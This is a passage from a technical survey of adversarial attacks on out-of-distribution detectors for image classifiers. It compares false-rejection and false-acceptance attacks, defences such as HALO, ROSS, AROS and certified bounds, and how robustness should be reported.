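|---|---|---|
| False rejection | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.07) |
| False acceptance | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.01 (0.07) |

The one-step figures don't compare the attacks fairly, because the false-rejection attack had a smaller budget. With many steps and equal budgets, the gap was small, and both attacks reversed the ranking almost completely. The scores themselves better support the prediction. A single step could raise the median score of OOD images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but no one-step attack lowered the median score of ID images below the 1st percentile.

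For uninformed attackers using one step, the order was reversed, and lowering the scores reduced AUROC more than raising them. Raising the scores makes ID images look more familiar too, so they mostly still score higher than OOD images. Lowering the scores affects ID images more than OOD images, which brings the two groups' scores closer together. For example, suppose an ID image scores 12 and an OOD image scores 7. Adding 10 to both scores leaves their order unchanged, but lowering both to 3 makes the images impossible to tell apart by score.

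This reversal concerns the ranking, which AUROC measures, but a deployed detector has a fixed threshold. With τ = 10, it would accept both images in the example after their scores went up, including the OOD one. An uninformed attacker can therefore cause many false acceptances while the AUROC hardly changes.

Someone who alters a picture of a particular stop sign or mailbox is an informed attacker. An uninformed attacker might tamper with a whole stream of inputs, as in the hospital example.

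The experiment used one dataset and one small convolutional network and measured only the maximum logit, so it can't show which attack is easier in general.

### The easier direction depends on the detector and the data

Stoica and colleagues compared false rejection and false acceptance attacks on more detectors. They ran PGD for 40 steps, either lowering the scores of ID images or raising those of OOD images, and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. Two of the scores were not described earlier. GEN is a generalised entropy of the class probabilities, and fDBD estimates how far an input lies from the class boundaries. The table shows the AUROC at a budget of 8/255.

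| Score | CIFAR-10, ID lowered | CIFAR-10, OOD raised | CIFAR-100, ID lowered | CIFAR-100, OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| Energy | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| GEN | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| fDBD | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

On CIFAR-10, raising OOD scores did more damage to every detector, as Dietterich and Guyer would expect. On CIFAR-100, the same was true for the softmax score, but the energy and GEN scores were slightly more vulnerable to lowering, and fDBD was equally vulnerable to both. The number of classes alone can't explain the difference, because an attacker lowering the energy score has to keep a hundred logits down on CIFAR-100 and only ten on CIFAR-10, yet the attack was more effective on CIFAR-100.

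Which attack is more effective can also depend on the budget. For the energy score on CIFAR-100, raising was slightly more effective at 2/255 (0.474, against 0.488 for lowering), but lowering was more effective at 4/255 (0.205, against 0.227 for raising). Differences this small are weak evidence of which attack is easier, and another search method might reverse them. The CIFAR-10 gap is much larger and appears at all three budgets.

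Lowering a classifier's confidence can take fewer queries than raising it, even when both attacks start from the same ID images. Obadinma and colleagues took traffic signs that a classifier recognised with about 90% confidence and changed the confidence by about ten percentage points. Lowering it took 12 queries on average, and raising it took 99. For images that started at about 80%, lowering it took 9 queries on average and raising it took 19.

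The shape of the softmax function probably explains much of this difference. With two classes, confidence p corresponds to a logit gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Going from 90% to 80% reduces the gap by 0.81, while going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.40. The changes are much closer in size when starting from 80%, where going down to 70% reduces the gap by 0.54 and going up to 90% increases it by 0.81. This test doesn't contradict the prediction about false acceptance, because it didn't include OOD images, and an image with 80% or 90% confidence may already be above the threshold.

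### Detectors that perturb the input themselves

ID and OOD images can react differently to a perturbation, and some detectors use this as a signal. Enevoldsen and colleagues scored each image by how much a one-step attack changed its maximum logit. This score had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the maximum logit itself. The two scores were strongly correlated, so measuring the change seemed to add little.

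According to Stoica and colleagues, ODIN, which perturbs inputs to raise their scores, gives some protection against attacks that raise scores, and PRO, which perturbs them to lower their scores, gives some against attacks that lower scores. A possible explanation is that when an attacker has already raised an OOD image's score as far as it will go, ODIN can't raise it much further but can still raise the scores of unmodified ID images, which closes part of the gap between them. If the attacker has instead lowered an ID image's score, ODIN raises that score but also raises the scores of unmodified OOD images, which may cancel the benefit. PRO has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

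The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 4/255. PRO and ROSS, the method Stoica and colleagues propose, are both applied to the fDBD score.

| Detector | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.324 | 0.218 |
| ODIN | 0.278 | 0.314 |
| fDBD | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| PRO with fDBD | 0.388 | 0.284 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.571 | 0.585 |

ODIN did better than the plain softmax score when the attacker raised scores and worse when the attacker lowered them. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two figures, but the values in its results table fit its explanation.) PRO helped against attacks that lowered scores and slightly hurt against attacks that raised them. The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-10, where PRO improved fDBD's AUROC at 8/255 against both kinds of attack, from 0.355 to 0.541 when scores were lowered and from 0.179 to 0.196 when they were raised.

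The size of the detector's own perturbation limits how much of the attacker's perturbation it can undo. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, ODIN changed each pixel value by 0.0014, about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, while the attacker could change it by a whole step.

### The median and spread of noisy scores

ROSS uses random noise, so it doesn't have to choose a direction. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes a base score, such as fDBD, for each. It then computes the median m of the scores and their spread d, which is their median distance from m. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores. ROSS uses the spread because Stoica and colleagues expect scores to be more stable around ID images than around OOD images.

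Stability alone can mislead, since some very unfamiliar images get scores that are low but stable. ROSS therefore rewards stability only if the median exceeds a limit c, which 95% of held-out ID images exceed:

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}(x) = \min(c, m) + \max(0, m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

The constant λ, usually 0.05, sets the size of the reward. If c = 5, an image with a median of 7 and a spread of 0.1 scores 5 + 2 × 1.5 = 8. With a spread of 0.5, it scores 7.2. An image with a median of 4 scores 4, whatever its spread.

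With fDBD as the base score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.591 when the attacker lowered ID scores and 0.588 when the attacker raised OOD scores. The protection is about equal in both directions but weak, since both values are close to chance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ROSS still accepted more than 80% of OOD images in both tests. These attacks targeted the base score, and an adaptive attack that Stoica and colleagues tried against ROSS itself did less damage.

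The noise also makes the detector worse when nobody is attacking. The table shows how the standard deviation of the noise affects ROSS on CIFAR-10, with GEN as the base score and an attack budget of 8/255.

| Noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, ID lowered | AUROC, OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

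With little noise, ROSS is still much more vulnerable to false acceptance than to false rejection. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 as a compromise, which lowers AUROC on unmodified images by about six points compared with the lowest noise level.

The spread helps less than the theory suggests. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, adding it to the median of the GEN scores raised the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.847 and cut the FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. On CIFAR-100, adding it made almost no difference. When the spread was used alone on CIFAR-100, with stable scores treated as a sign that an image was ID, the AUROC was 0.34, so ID images usually had less stable scores than OOD images. The same was true on ImageNet, where the AUROC was 0.38.

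## Does a defence against one attack protect against the others?

A defence against one attack protects only partly against the others. ROSS leaves the network unchanged and makes its scores less sensitive to perturbations. Most other defences train the network to give the right output on attacked images, which protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Training against misclassification is a partial exception, because it also gives the detector some protection against both false acceptance and false rejection.

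### Outlier exposure

Most of these defences build on outlier exposure, which involves no attack. The developers collect a large set of unlabelled OOD images, the outliers, and train the classifier to be unsure about them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\, L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\, \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on ID images, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Chen and colleagues' false-rejection attack minimises the same ℓ on ID images, so it pushes the network's output for an ID image towards the nearly uniform output that the network has learned to give outliers.

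The outliers have to cover the kinds of OOD image the system will receive without including any ID content, which is hard to arrange. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) took 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images and filtered out the CIFAR images. Some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes remained, and training on those lowers the network's confidence on images it should accept.

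### What each method attacks during training

Adversarial training is the standard defence for classifiers. It uses PGD to find a harmful perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The other methods use different losses and perturb different images.

In the table, x is an ID image, x′ is an outlier, and each maximum runs over the perturbations δ within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. U is the uniform distribution.

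| Method | Attacks | Loss on ID images | Loss on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | nothing | $L(x)$ | $\lambda\,\ell(x')$ |
| Adversarial training | ID images | $\max L(x+\delta)$ | none |
| TRADES | ID images | $L(x) + \beta \max \text{KL}(p(x), p(x+\delta))$ | none |
| ACET | outliers | $L(x)$ | $\lambda \max \ell(x'+\delta)$ |
| ALOE, RATIO | both | $\max L(x+\delta)$ | $\lambda \max \ell(x'+\delta)$ |
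| HALO | both | TRADES loss plus a helper term | $\eta\,[\text{KL}(p(x'), U) + \beta \max \text{KL}(p(x'), p(x'+\delta))]$ |

The TRADES loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another, a KL divergence, that penalises any change in the class probabilities under attack. The KL term can also help the detector. In the earlier three-class example, it is 2.67 for the misclassification attack and 0.45 for the false-rejection attack, which lowers confidence without changing the label. Adversarial training also penalises this drop in confidence, because the drop raises the cross-entropy. Both methods therefore discourage false rejection, though much less strongly than misclassification. Neither method's loss includes OOD images.

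OSAD also attacks only ID images. It adds layers that remove noise from the features, and it trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one.

ACET, from Hein and colleagues, attacks only outliers. The original version penalises the logarithm of the highest class probability instead of ℓ, but Bitterwolf and colleagues say this usually makes little difference. ATOM also attacks only outliers, but it selects informative ones instead of drawing them at random.

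ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, attacks both ID images and outliers. RATIO uses the same loss but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

ATD's discriminator D uses the features h of a robustly trained classifier and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}} \log \min_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \log\left(1 - \max_{\delta} D(h(x'+\delta))\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)$$

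The minimum in the first term is a false-rejection attack, and the maximum in the second is a false-acceptance attack. In the third term, a generator network G turns random numbers z into artificial features meant to pass as ID. The weight α, set to 0.5, sets the balance between real and artificial outliers.

HALO applies the TRADES idea to both ID images and outliers. As training proceeds, the model's output on clean images becomes confident for ID images and nearly uniform for outliers. Searching for the perturbation that changes this output most then amounts to a false-rejection attack on ID images and a false-acceptance attack on outliers.

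Adversarial training tends to keep a network's output constant well beyond the perturbation budget, which lowers accuracy on clean images. HALO's helper term addresses this by doubling the perturbation and training the network to give the resulting image, x + 2δ, the label that an ordinary classifier gives to x + δ.

### When the margins compete

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the effect of these choices with inputs of only two coordinates. Two ID classes each fill a square with sides of 3 units, outliers fill two more squares in opposite corners, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1.5. They train four small networks, all with outlier exposure, and use a softmax detector with a threshold of 0.9.

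| Attacked in training | Robust on ID points | Robust on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| ID points | yes | no |
| Outliers | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |

The last row can't be exactly right, because the areas an attacker can reach from the two classes touch along a short line, and near that line the confidence has to pass through 0.5 as the label changes. But the other rows show that a network can have one kind of robustness and lack the other.

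The example has room for both, because the outliers are 4 units from the nearest ID square and a margin of 1.5 on each side totals only 3 units.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use a similar two-dimensional picture, in which the ID and OOD margins limit each other. When they attacked only the ID points in training, the region that the detector accepts grew around those points, but less on the side facing the outliers. When they attacked only the outliers, the region shrank on that side, which made the detector slightly more robust on OOD points and less robust on ID points. When they attacked both, the ID margin grew mainly in directions without outliers.

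A one-dimensional example shows the conflict. Suppose ID inputs lie between 0 and 4, OOD inputs start at 6, and the attacker can move an input by 1. Only a boundary at 5 stops both false acceptance and false rejection. If OOD inputs started at 5.5, no boundary would stop both, and the developers would have to choose which error to allow.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show why the choice of training outliers matters. Suppose the real OOD inputs start at 6 but the training outliers start at 8. Any boundary from 5 to 7 then withstands every attack in training. If training settles on 7, the detector accepts real OOD inputs between 6 and 7 even without an attack, and an attacker can get those between 7 and 8 accepted too. Training with outliers close to the ID data rules out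 such boundaries.

### Seven methods under each attack

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and the same training set-up for all of them. The auxiliary outliers came from TIN597, and the test used six other OOD datasets. They ran the attack for 40 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255, and adapted it to the unusual designs of ATOM and ATD. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

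| Method | Attacked in training | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | nothing | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | outliers | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| TRADES | ID images | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 |
| OSAD | ID images | 0.745 | 0.518 | 0.549 | 0.332 |
| ALOE | both | 0.738 | 0.508 | 0.537 | 0.319 |
| ATD | both | 0.801 | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
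| HALO | both | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

ATOM's protection against false acceptance barely carried over to false rejection. Training on attacked outliers raised the AUROC under false-acceptance attacks from 0.002 to 0.498, which is chance level, but under false-rejection attacks it stayed close to zero. The gap was clearer on the other OOD datasets. On textures, for example, ATOM's AUROC was 0.768 when the attacker changed the OOD images and 0.114 when the attacker changed the ID images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with a different mix of OOD data, with AUROCs of 0.447 and 0.156 respectively.

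TRADES transferred better. It trains on no OOD images, yet it did slightly better under false-acceptance attacks than under false-rejection attacks. It also beat ALOE, which trains against both. A likely reason is that TRADES limits how far a small change to the pixels can move the class probabilities, and this smoothness extends to images outside the training distribution.

The last column is a harder test because the attacker has a full budget on both sides of the comparison. HALO was the best method there but still scored just below chance. When the OOD data were MNIST digits, ATD did far better than HALO (AUROC 0.955 against 0.771). Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's discriminator overfitted to this simple dataset.

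### Robustness costs clean detection

Outlier exposure and HALO used the same outliers, but HALO's AUROC on unmodified CIFAR-100 images was seven points lower. Mirzaei and Mathis report a similar drop from adversarial training without outliers. With the softmax score and the same pair of datasets, an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.879 on clean images and an adversarially trained one had 0.793. When they attacked both ID and OOD images, the AUROCs fell to 0.000 and 0.160, so detection was still much worse than chance with adversarial training.

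HALO's FPR95 against CIFAR-100 was 57% without an attack and 73% under either attack. Both are high error rates for a deployed detector, whichever class counts as positive. Outlier exposure's FPR95 without an attack was 37%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If only an organisation's own staff can send images to the system, the extra errors in everyday use may do more harm than the defence prevents.

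### Equal robust accuracy, unequal detectors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also measured classification accuracy, but only for HALO and the methods most similar to it. They chose the settings so that all the classifiers had about the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks on the classifier. HAT is TRADES with the helper term but without outliers. The AUROC values are averages over the six OOD datasets.

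| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, ID attacked | AUROC, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6% | 48.0% | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.608 |
| HAT | 83.6% | 47.6% | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.626 |
| HALO without the helper term | 83.4% | 47.1% | 0.902 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| HALO | 84.2% | 47.6% | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 |

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to the detector's robustness. HALO and TRADES resist misclassification about equally well, but HALO's AUROC is about 20 points higher under either attack on the detector.

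Most of that lead exists before any attack. A false-rejection attack lowered the AUROC of both methods by about 14 points, and a false-acceptance attack lowered it by 11 to 12. Adversarial training seems to limit how much an attack lowers the AUROC, while the outliers raise the AUROC before the attack. Outlier exposure without adversarial training gives a high AUROC that an attack reduces to almost nothing.

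With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, HALO and TRADES had the same robust accuracy, 22.8%, but HALO's clean accuracy was higher, at 60.5% compared with 58.0%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' accuracy figures for OSAD and ATD are not comparable with those in the table. ATD's feature extractor was trained on extra images, which make a classifier considerably more accurate and more robust.

HALO has separate weights for the attacks on ID images and on outliers, so developers can try to favour protection against one type of attack. Shifting the weight from outliers to ID images had only a small effect, changing the average AUROC from 0.776 to 0.780 under false-rejection attacks and from 0.807 to 0.804 under false-acceptance attacks. More extreme settings lowered both scores.

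### Easier and harder data

The ranking of the methods depends on the data. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, TRADES had an AUROC of 0.464 under false-rejection attacks and 0.481 under false-acceptance attacks, while HALO had 0.425 and 0.430. TRADES, which attacks only ID images, gave more protection against both attacks here, although neither method reached chance level.

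Having more classes doesn't explain most of the decline from CIFAR-10. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on only 25 of the 100 classes, the two figures rose to no more than 0.51.

At the other extreme, HALO kept an AUROC of 0.983 under both false-rejection and false-acceptance attacks when the ID data were German traffic signs and the OOD data were textures. TRADES had 0.827 under false-rejection attacks and 0.762 under false-acceptance attacks, and outlier exposure had 0.048 and 0.150. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose textures to stand in for conditions such as fog. Textures look very different from traffic signs, so this result is weak evidence of how well HALO would protect a sign classifier when the OOD input is an unfamiliar sign.

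### How much comes from the classifier's features?

A robust classifier can make the detector that uses it more robust. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of ATD. They averaged their results over eight OOD datasets, most of which are easier to distinguish from CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is.

| Features from | Discriminator trained under attack | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked |
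|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary classifier | yes | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 |
| a robust classifier | no | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 |
| a robust classifier | yes | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 |

The robust classifier was trained only on attacked in-distribution images with their class labels. But its features gave the detector most of its protection against both false acceptance and false rejection, even when the discriminator was trained without attacks. Attacking the discriminator during training added another 10 to 14 points, but helped very little when the discriminator used ordinary features.

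Another of their comparisons doesn't fit the two-dimensional pictures. They trained two classifiers on attacked ID images, one with unmodified outliers and the other with attacked outliers, as in ALOE. With the softmax score, attacking the outliers raised the AUROC under false-rejection attacks from 0.544 to 0.664, but only from 0.527 to 0.538 under false-acceptance attacks, where it should have helped most. The AUROC without an attack also rose, from 0.780 to 0.843, which may account for part of the gain. With real images, training against one kind of attack evidently doesn't always help most against that kind.

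A defence against misclassification can even make false acceptance easier. Purification methods use a generative model to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. Mirzaei and Mathis point out that a generative model trained only on ID data tends to move unfamiliar images towards the ID data as well. They tested AdvRAD, a purification-based detector, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Its AUROC was only 0.610 without an attack and 0.490 when both ID and OOD images were attacked.

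### More recent defences

The method that Mirzaei and Mathis propose, AROS, needs no outlier images. It works in four steps.

1. Train a classifier on attacked ID images and keep its features.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each class, and draw artificial outliers from the regions where the distribution gives low likelihood.
3. Pass the features through a layer that lets them evolve according to a learned rule, dz/dt = h(z). Train this layer so that ID features and artificial outliers settle at separate stable points.
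4. Use a final layer to read off whether the result is ID or OOD.

The third step relies on Lyapunov stability, a concept from dynamical systems theory. If a point is asymptotically stable, any state that starts close enough to it returns to it over time, so the effect of a small perturbation should die out. The training loss encourages a condition on the derivatives of h that guarantees asymptotic stability, but the condition doesn't guarantee that every perturbation within the budget leaves the state close enough to return.

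Mirzaei and Mathis attacked ID and OOD images together, with 1,000 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Detector | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| AROS without the stability terms | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| AROS without an adversarially trained classifier | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Best other method under attack (RODEO) | 0.756 | 0.378 |

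An attack on only in-distribution or only out-of-distribution images doesn't change the scores of the other kind, so it should reduce the AUROC less than an attack on both. If the AUROC of 0.801 is accurate, AROS should keep an AUROC of at least 0.801 against false acceptance or false rejection attacks alone.

That would be a very large advance, since HALO reached 0.489 on the same pair of datasets in its own paper. Other attacks lowered AROS's figure only to 0.764. But a layer that draws nearby inputs to the same point also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so the result depends heavily on how strong the attacks are.

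SaGD, a sharpness-aware method from Li and colleagues from August 2025, also uses no outliers. It trains on ID images perturbed by an attack on the classifier's output. Adversarial training can make the loss change abruptly with small changes to the weights, which hinders learning, so SaGD searches for weights where the loss stays low under such changes. The detector scores an image by its distance to one of its nearest training images in feature space.

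With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SaGD's AUROC was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD. ATD's fell from 0.942 to 0.796 in the same test. However, the five attacks in this comparison are standard attacks on classifiers and appear to target the predicted label instead of the distance score. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, SaGD's AUROC was slightly higher under PGD (0.881) than without an attack (0.873), whereas an effective attack on the score would have lowered it. The results are good evidence that SaGD's detector still works after an attack on the classifier, but they don't measure its resistance to attacks that cause false acceptance or false rejection.

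ROSS, from 2026, does have results for each direction, but on CIFAR-10 both are close to chance.

### Certificates against false acceptance

All these figures depend on attacks that may have missed a harmful perturbation. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can cause a given error. GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, computes an upper bound on the classifier's confidence that holds everywhere within ε of an OOD image. If the bound is below τ, a softmax detector rejects every perturbed version of the image within ε.

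GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which follows the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For the first layer, each input value can lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. Suppose a layer has weights W, biases b and the ReLU function, and its inputs lie between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$. Its outputs then lie between

$$\underline{v} = \text{ReLU}\left(\max(W,0)\,\underline{u} + \min(W,0)\,\overline{u} + b\right)$$

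$$\overline{v} = \text{ReLU}\left(\max(W,0)\,\overline{u} + \min(W,0)\,\underline{u} + b\right)$$

The formulas split the weights by sign. To make an output as large as possible, an attacker would raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights.

Take an image with just two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The first value can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The layer has two units:

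| Unit | Unmodified | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.8 | 2(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2(0.7) − 0.3 = 1.1 |
| $v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 0.3)$ | 0.1 | 0 (ReLU replaces −0.1) | 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the logit of A exceeds that of B by v₁ + 2v₂. This gap is 1.0 for the unmodified image, which gives A a confidence of 0.73. Under attack, the bounds put the gap between 0.5 and 1.1 + 2(0.3) = 1.7, so A's confidence can't exceed 0.85.

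This proves that the detector rejects every perturbed version of the image if τ = 0.9, but not if τ = 0.8, even though no attack would succeed in that case either. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe. The bound of 1.7 assumes that both units reach their highest values at once, but v₁ is highest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and v₂ is highest when the reverse is true. The true maximum of the gap is 1.1, which gives a confidence of 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8.

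With K classes, let d_kl be the upper bound on the gap z_k − z_l. The limit on the confidence is

$$\max_i p_i(x+\delta) \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-d_{kl}}}$$

In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds on an ordinary network can be too wide to be of any use. GOOD therefore makes them small during training. For each outlier, it minimises

$$\log\left(\frac{(\max_{k,l} d_{kl})^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

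This loss is lowest when all the logits are equal everywhere within ε of the outlier. The logarithm keeps the very large bounds at the start of training from overwhelming the classification loss.

In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a chimpanzee photograph from CIFAR-100. Its confidence in every class provably stays below 22.7% if each pixel value changes by up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. With ten classes, the highest confidence can't be lower than 10%. The guarantees also extended to OOD datasets not used in training, with almost no loss in classification accuracy.

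The certificate can increase ordinary false rejections, though. Some outliers resemble CIFAR-10 images so closely that forcing low confidence all around them also lowers confidence on many ID images. To avoid this, Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the worst-case loss only to the outliers with the lowest bounds in each batch, for example the lowest 80%. For the rest, they penalise only confidence on the unmodified image.

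ProoD, a later method by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, joins a certified detector to a standard classifier. If the detector gives a probability q that the input is ID, and the classifier gives class k a probability p_k, the combined output is

$$q\,p_k + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

The most probable class doesn't change, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. If the certificate shows that q can't exceed 0.1 near an OOD image, then with ten classes the combined confidence can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19.

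### Which errors does a certificate rule out?

GOOD and ProoD put an upper bound on the confidence on OOD inputs, which rules out false acceptance. Neither bound prevents an attacker from lowering the confidence on an ID image or changing its predicted label. GOOD uses the ordinary classification loss on ID images, and ProoD's classifier is a standard network.

Certificates for classifiers usually guarantee only that the label stays the same. The true class then keeps the largest logit, but its lead may be so small that a softmax detector rejects the image.

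Interval bounds can also protect an ID image from false rejection. The probability of the true class y satisfies

$$p_y(x+\delta) \ge \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{d_{ly}}}$$

In the two-class example, the gap in favour of A is at least 0.5, so if the image were a genuine A, the classifier's confidence would stay at least 0.62. A detector with τ = 0.6 would accept the image under any allowed perturbation, and the label would be right. GOOD's training isn't designed to raise this lower limit, so the guarantee could fail for most ID images.

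A different construction covers both detector errors at once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work by Béthune, Novello and colleagues on one-class detectors built from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the Euclidean length of the change to the input. If such a network computes the score s, then for any perturbation of length r or less:

- The detector accepts every perturbed version of an ID input with s(x) ≥ τ + r.
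- The detector rejects every perturbed version of an OOD input with s(x) < τ − r.

| Guarantee | Misclassification | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same | yes | no | no |
| Confidence stays below τ on an OOD input (GOOD, ProoD) | no | yes | no |
| Probability of the true class stays at or above τ, with τ > 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| A 1-Lipschitz score | no | yes | yes |

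The Lipschitz guarantee is hard to meet at the perturbation budgets common in this field. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. To certify both ID and OOD images against every such change, their scores would have to lie at least 3.48 apart, even though the score can change by no more than the Euclidean length of the change to the image.

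## Which figures show each kind of error?

An evaluation needs a separate error rate for each attack, because a system that resists one attack can still fail under another. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, papers on attacked detectors mostly report AUROC and FPR95 instead. Either figure can stay the same when an attack succeeds, or worsen in a way that suggests the wrong kind of error.

### A reporting scheme

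Five figures cover the attacks. Each belongs beside its value on unmodified images.

| Figure | Images attacked | Attacker's goal | Value without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | ID | a wrong label from the classifier | clean accuracy |
| Accepted errors, M | ID | a wrong label that the detector accepts | share of ID images accepted with a wrong label |
| False rejections, R | ID | a score below τ | share of ID images rejected, usually 5% |
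| False acceptances, A | OOD | a score of at least τ | share of OOD images accepted |
| AUROC, both attacked | ID and OOD | a reversed ranking | clean AUROC |

Robust accuracy is computed without the detector. M, R and A describe the system as deployed, so all three need the same threshold τ. Evaluators have to fix τ before any attack, using clean ID images that are not in the test set. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues do this in their work on classifiers that can reject. They hold back 1,000 images and set each method's threshold to reject 5% of the held-back CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labels correctly. They count only correctly labelled images because rejecting wrongly labelled ones is useful.

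Once τ is fixed, R depends only on the ID images and A only on the OOD images, so attacking both kinds of image at once gives the same error rates as attacking each kind separately. The combined attack matters only for measures such as AUROC that compare the two groups.

The clean values show how much of the error the attack caused. If R is 25% under attack and the detector already rejects 5% of clean images, the attack caused 20 of those percentage points. The clean values also reveal detectors that perform poorly even without an attack. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out, a detector that flags every input as OOD has an AUROC of 0.5 under every attack, which is higher than many of the methods they tested.

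Attacks are slow to run, so Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 images per dataset. At that sample size, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a one-point lead may be noise.

### What a pooled figure hides

Chen and colleagues, who introduced ALOE, summarise a detector by its detection error, the average of its false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. A detector has a detection error of 25% if it rejects half of the attacked ID images and makes no false acceptances, or if it accepts half of the attacked OOD images and makes no false rejections.

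They also report the lowest detection error that any threshold achieves on the attacked images. An operator couldn't choose that threshold without knowing the attack in advance. For the Mahalanobis detector on traffic signs, the lowest error under attack was 29.8%. At the threshold used to compute its FPR95, the detector accepted 100% of the OOD images, so the average of its false acceptance and false rejection rates was at least 50%.

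AUROC has the same weakness when both kinds of image are attacked. The table gives four results from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, with an attack budget of 8/255 in the first two rows and 2/255 in the other two.

| ID data, OOD data | Method | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 1.000 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
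| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | ATOM | 0.973 | 0.063 | 0.615 | 0.001 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | OSAD | 0.507 | 0.441 | 0.440 | 0.375 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | HALO | 0.609 | 0.468 | 0.463 | 0.334 |

ATOM has some resistance to false acceptance, which may be all that a content filter needs, but the last column alone makes it look as useless as outlier exposure. In the other pair, OSAD has the better figure in the last column and the worse figure in every other column. It could barely tell the two datasets apart before the attack, so the attack could not lower its score much.

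The same reversal appeared when Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied HALO's settings. Raising the weight of its robustness terms from 3 to 6 increased the AUROC when the attacker changed both kinds of image, but lowered it when the attacker changed either kind alone.

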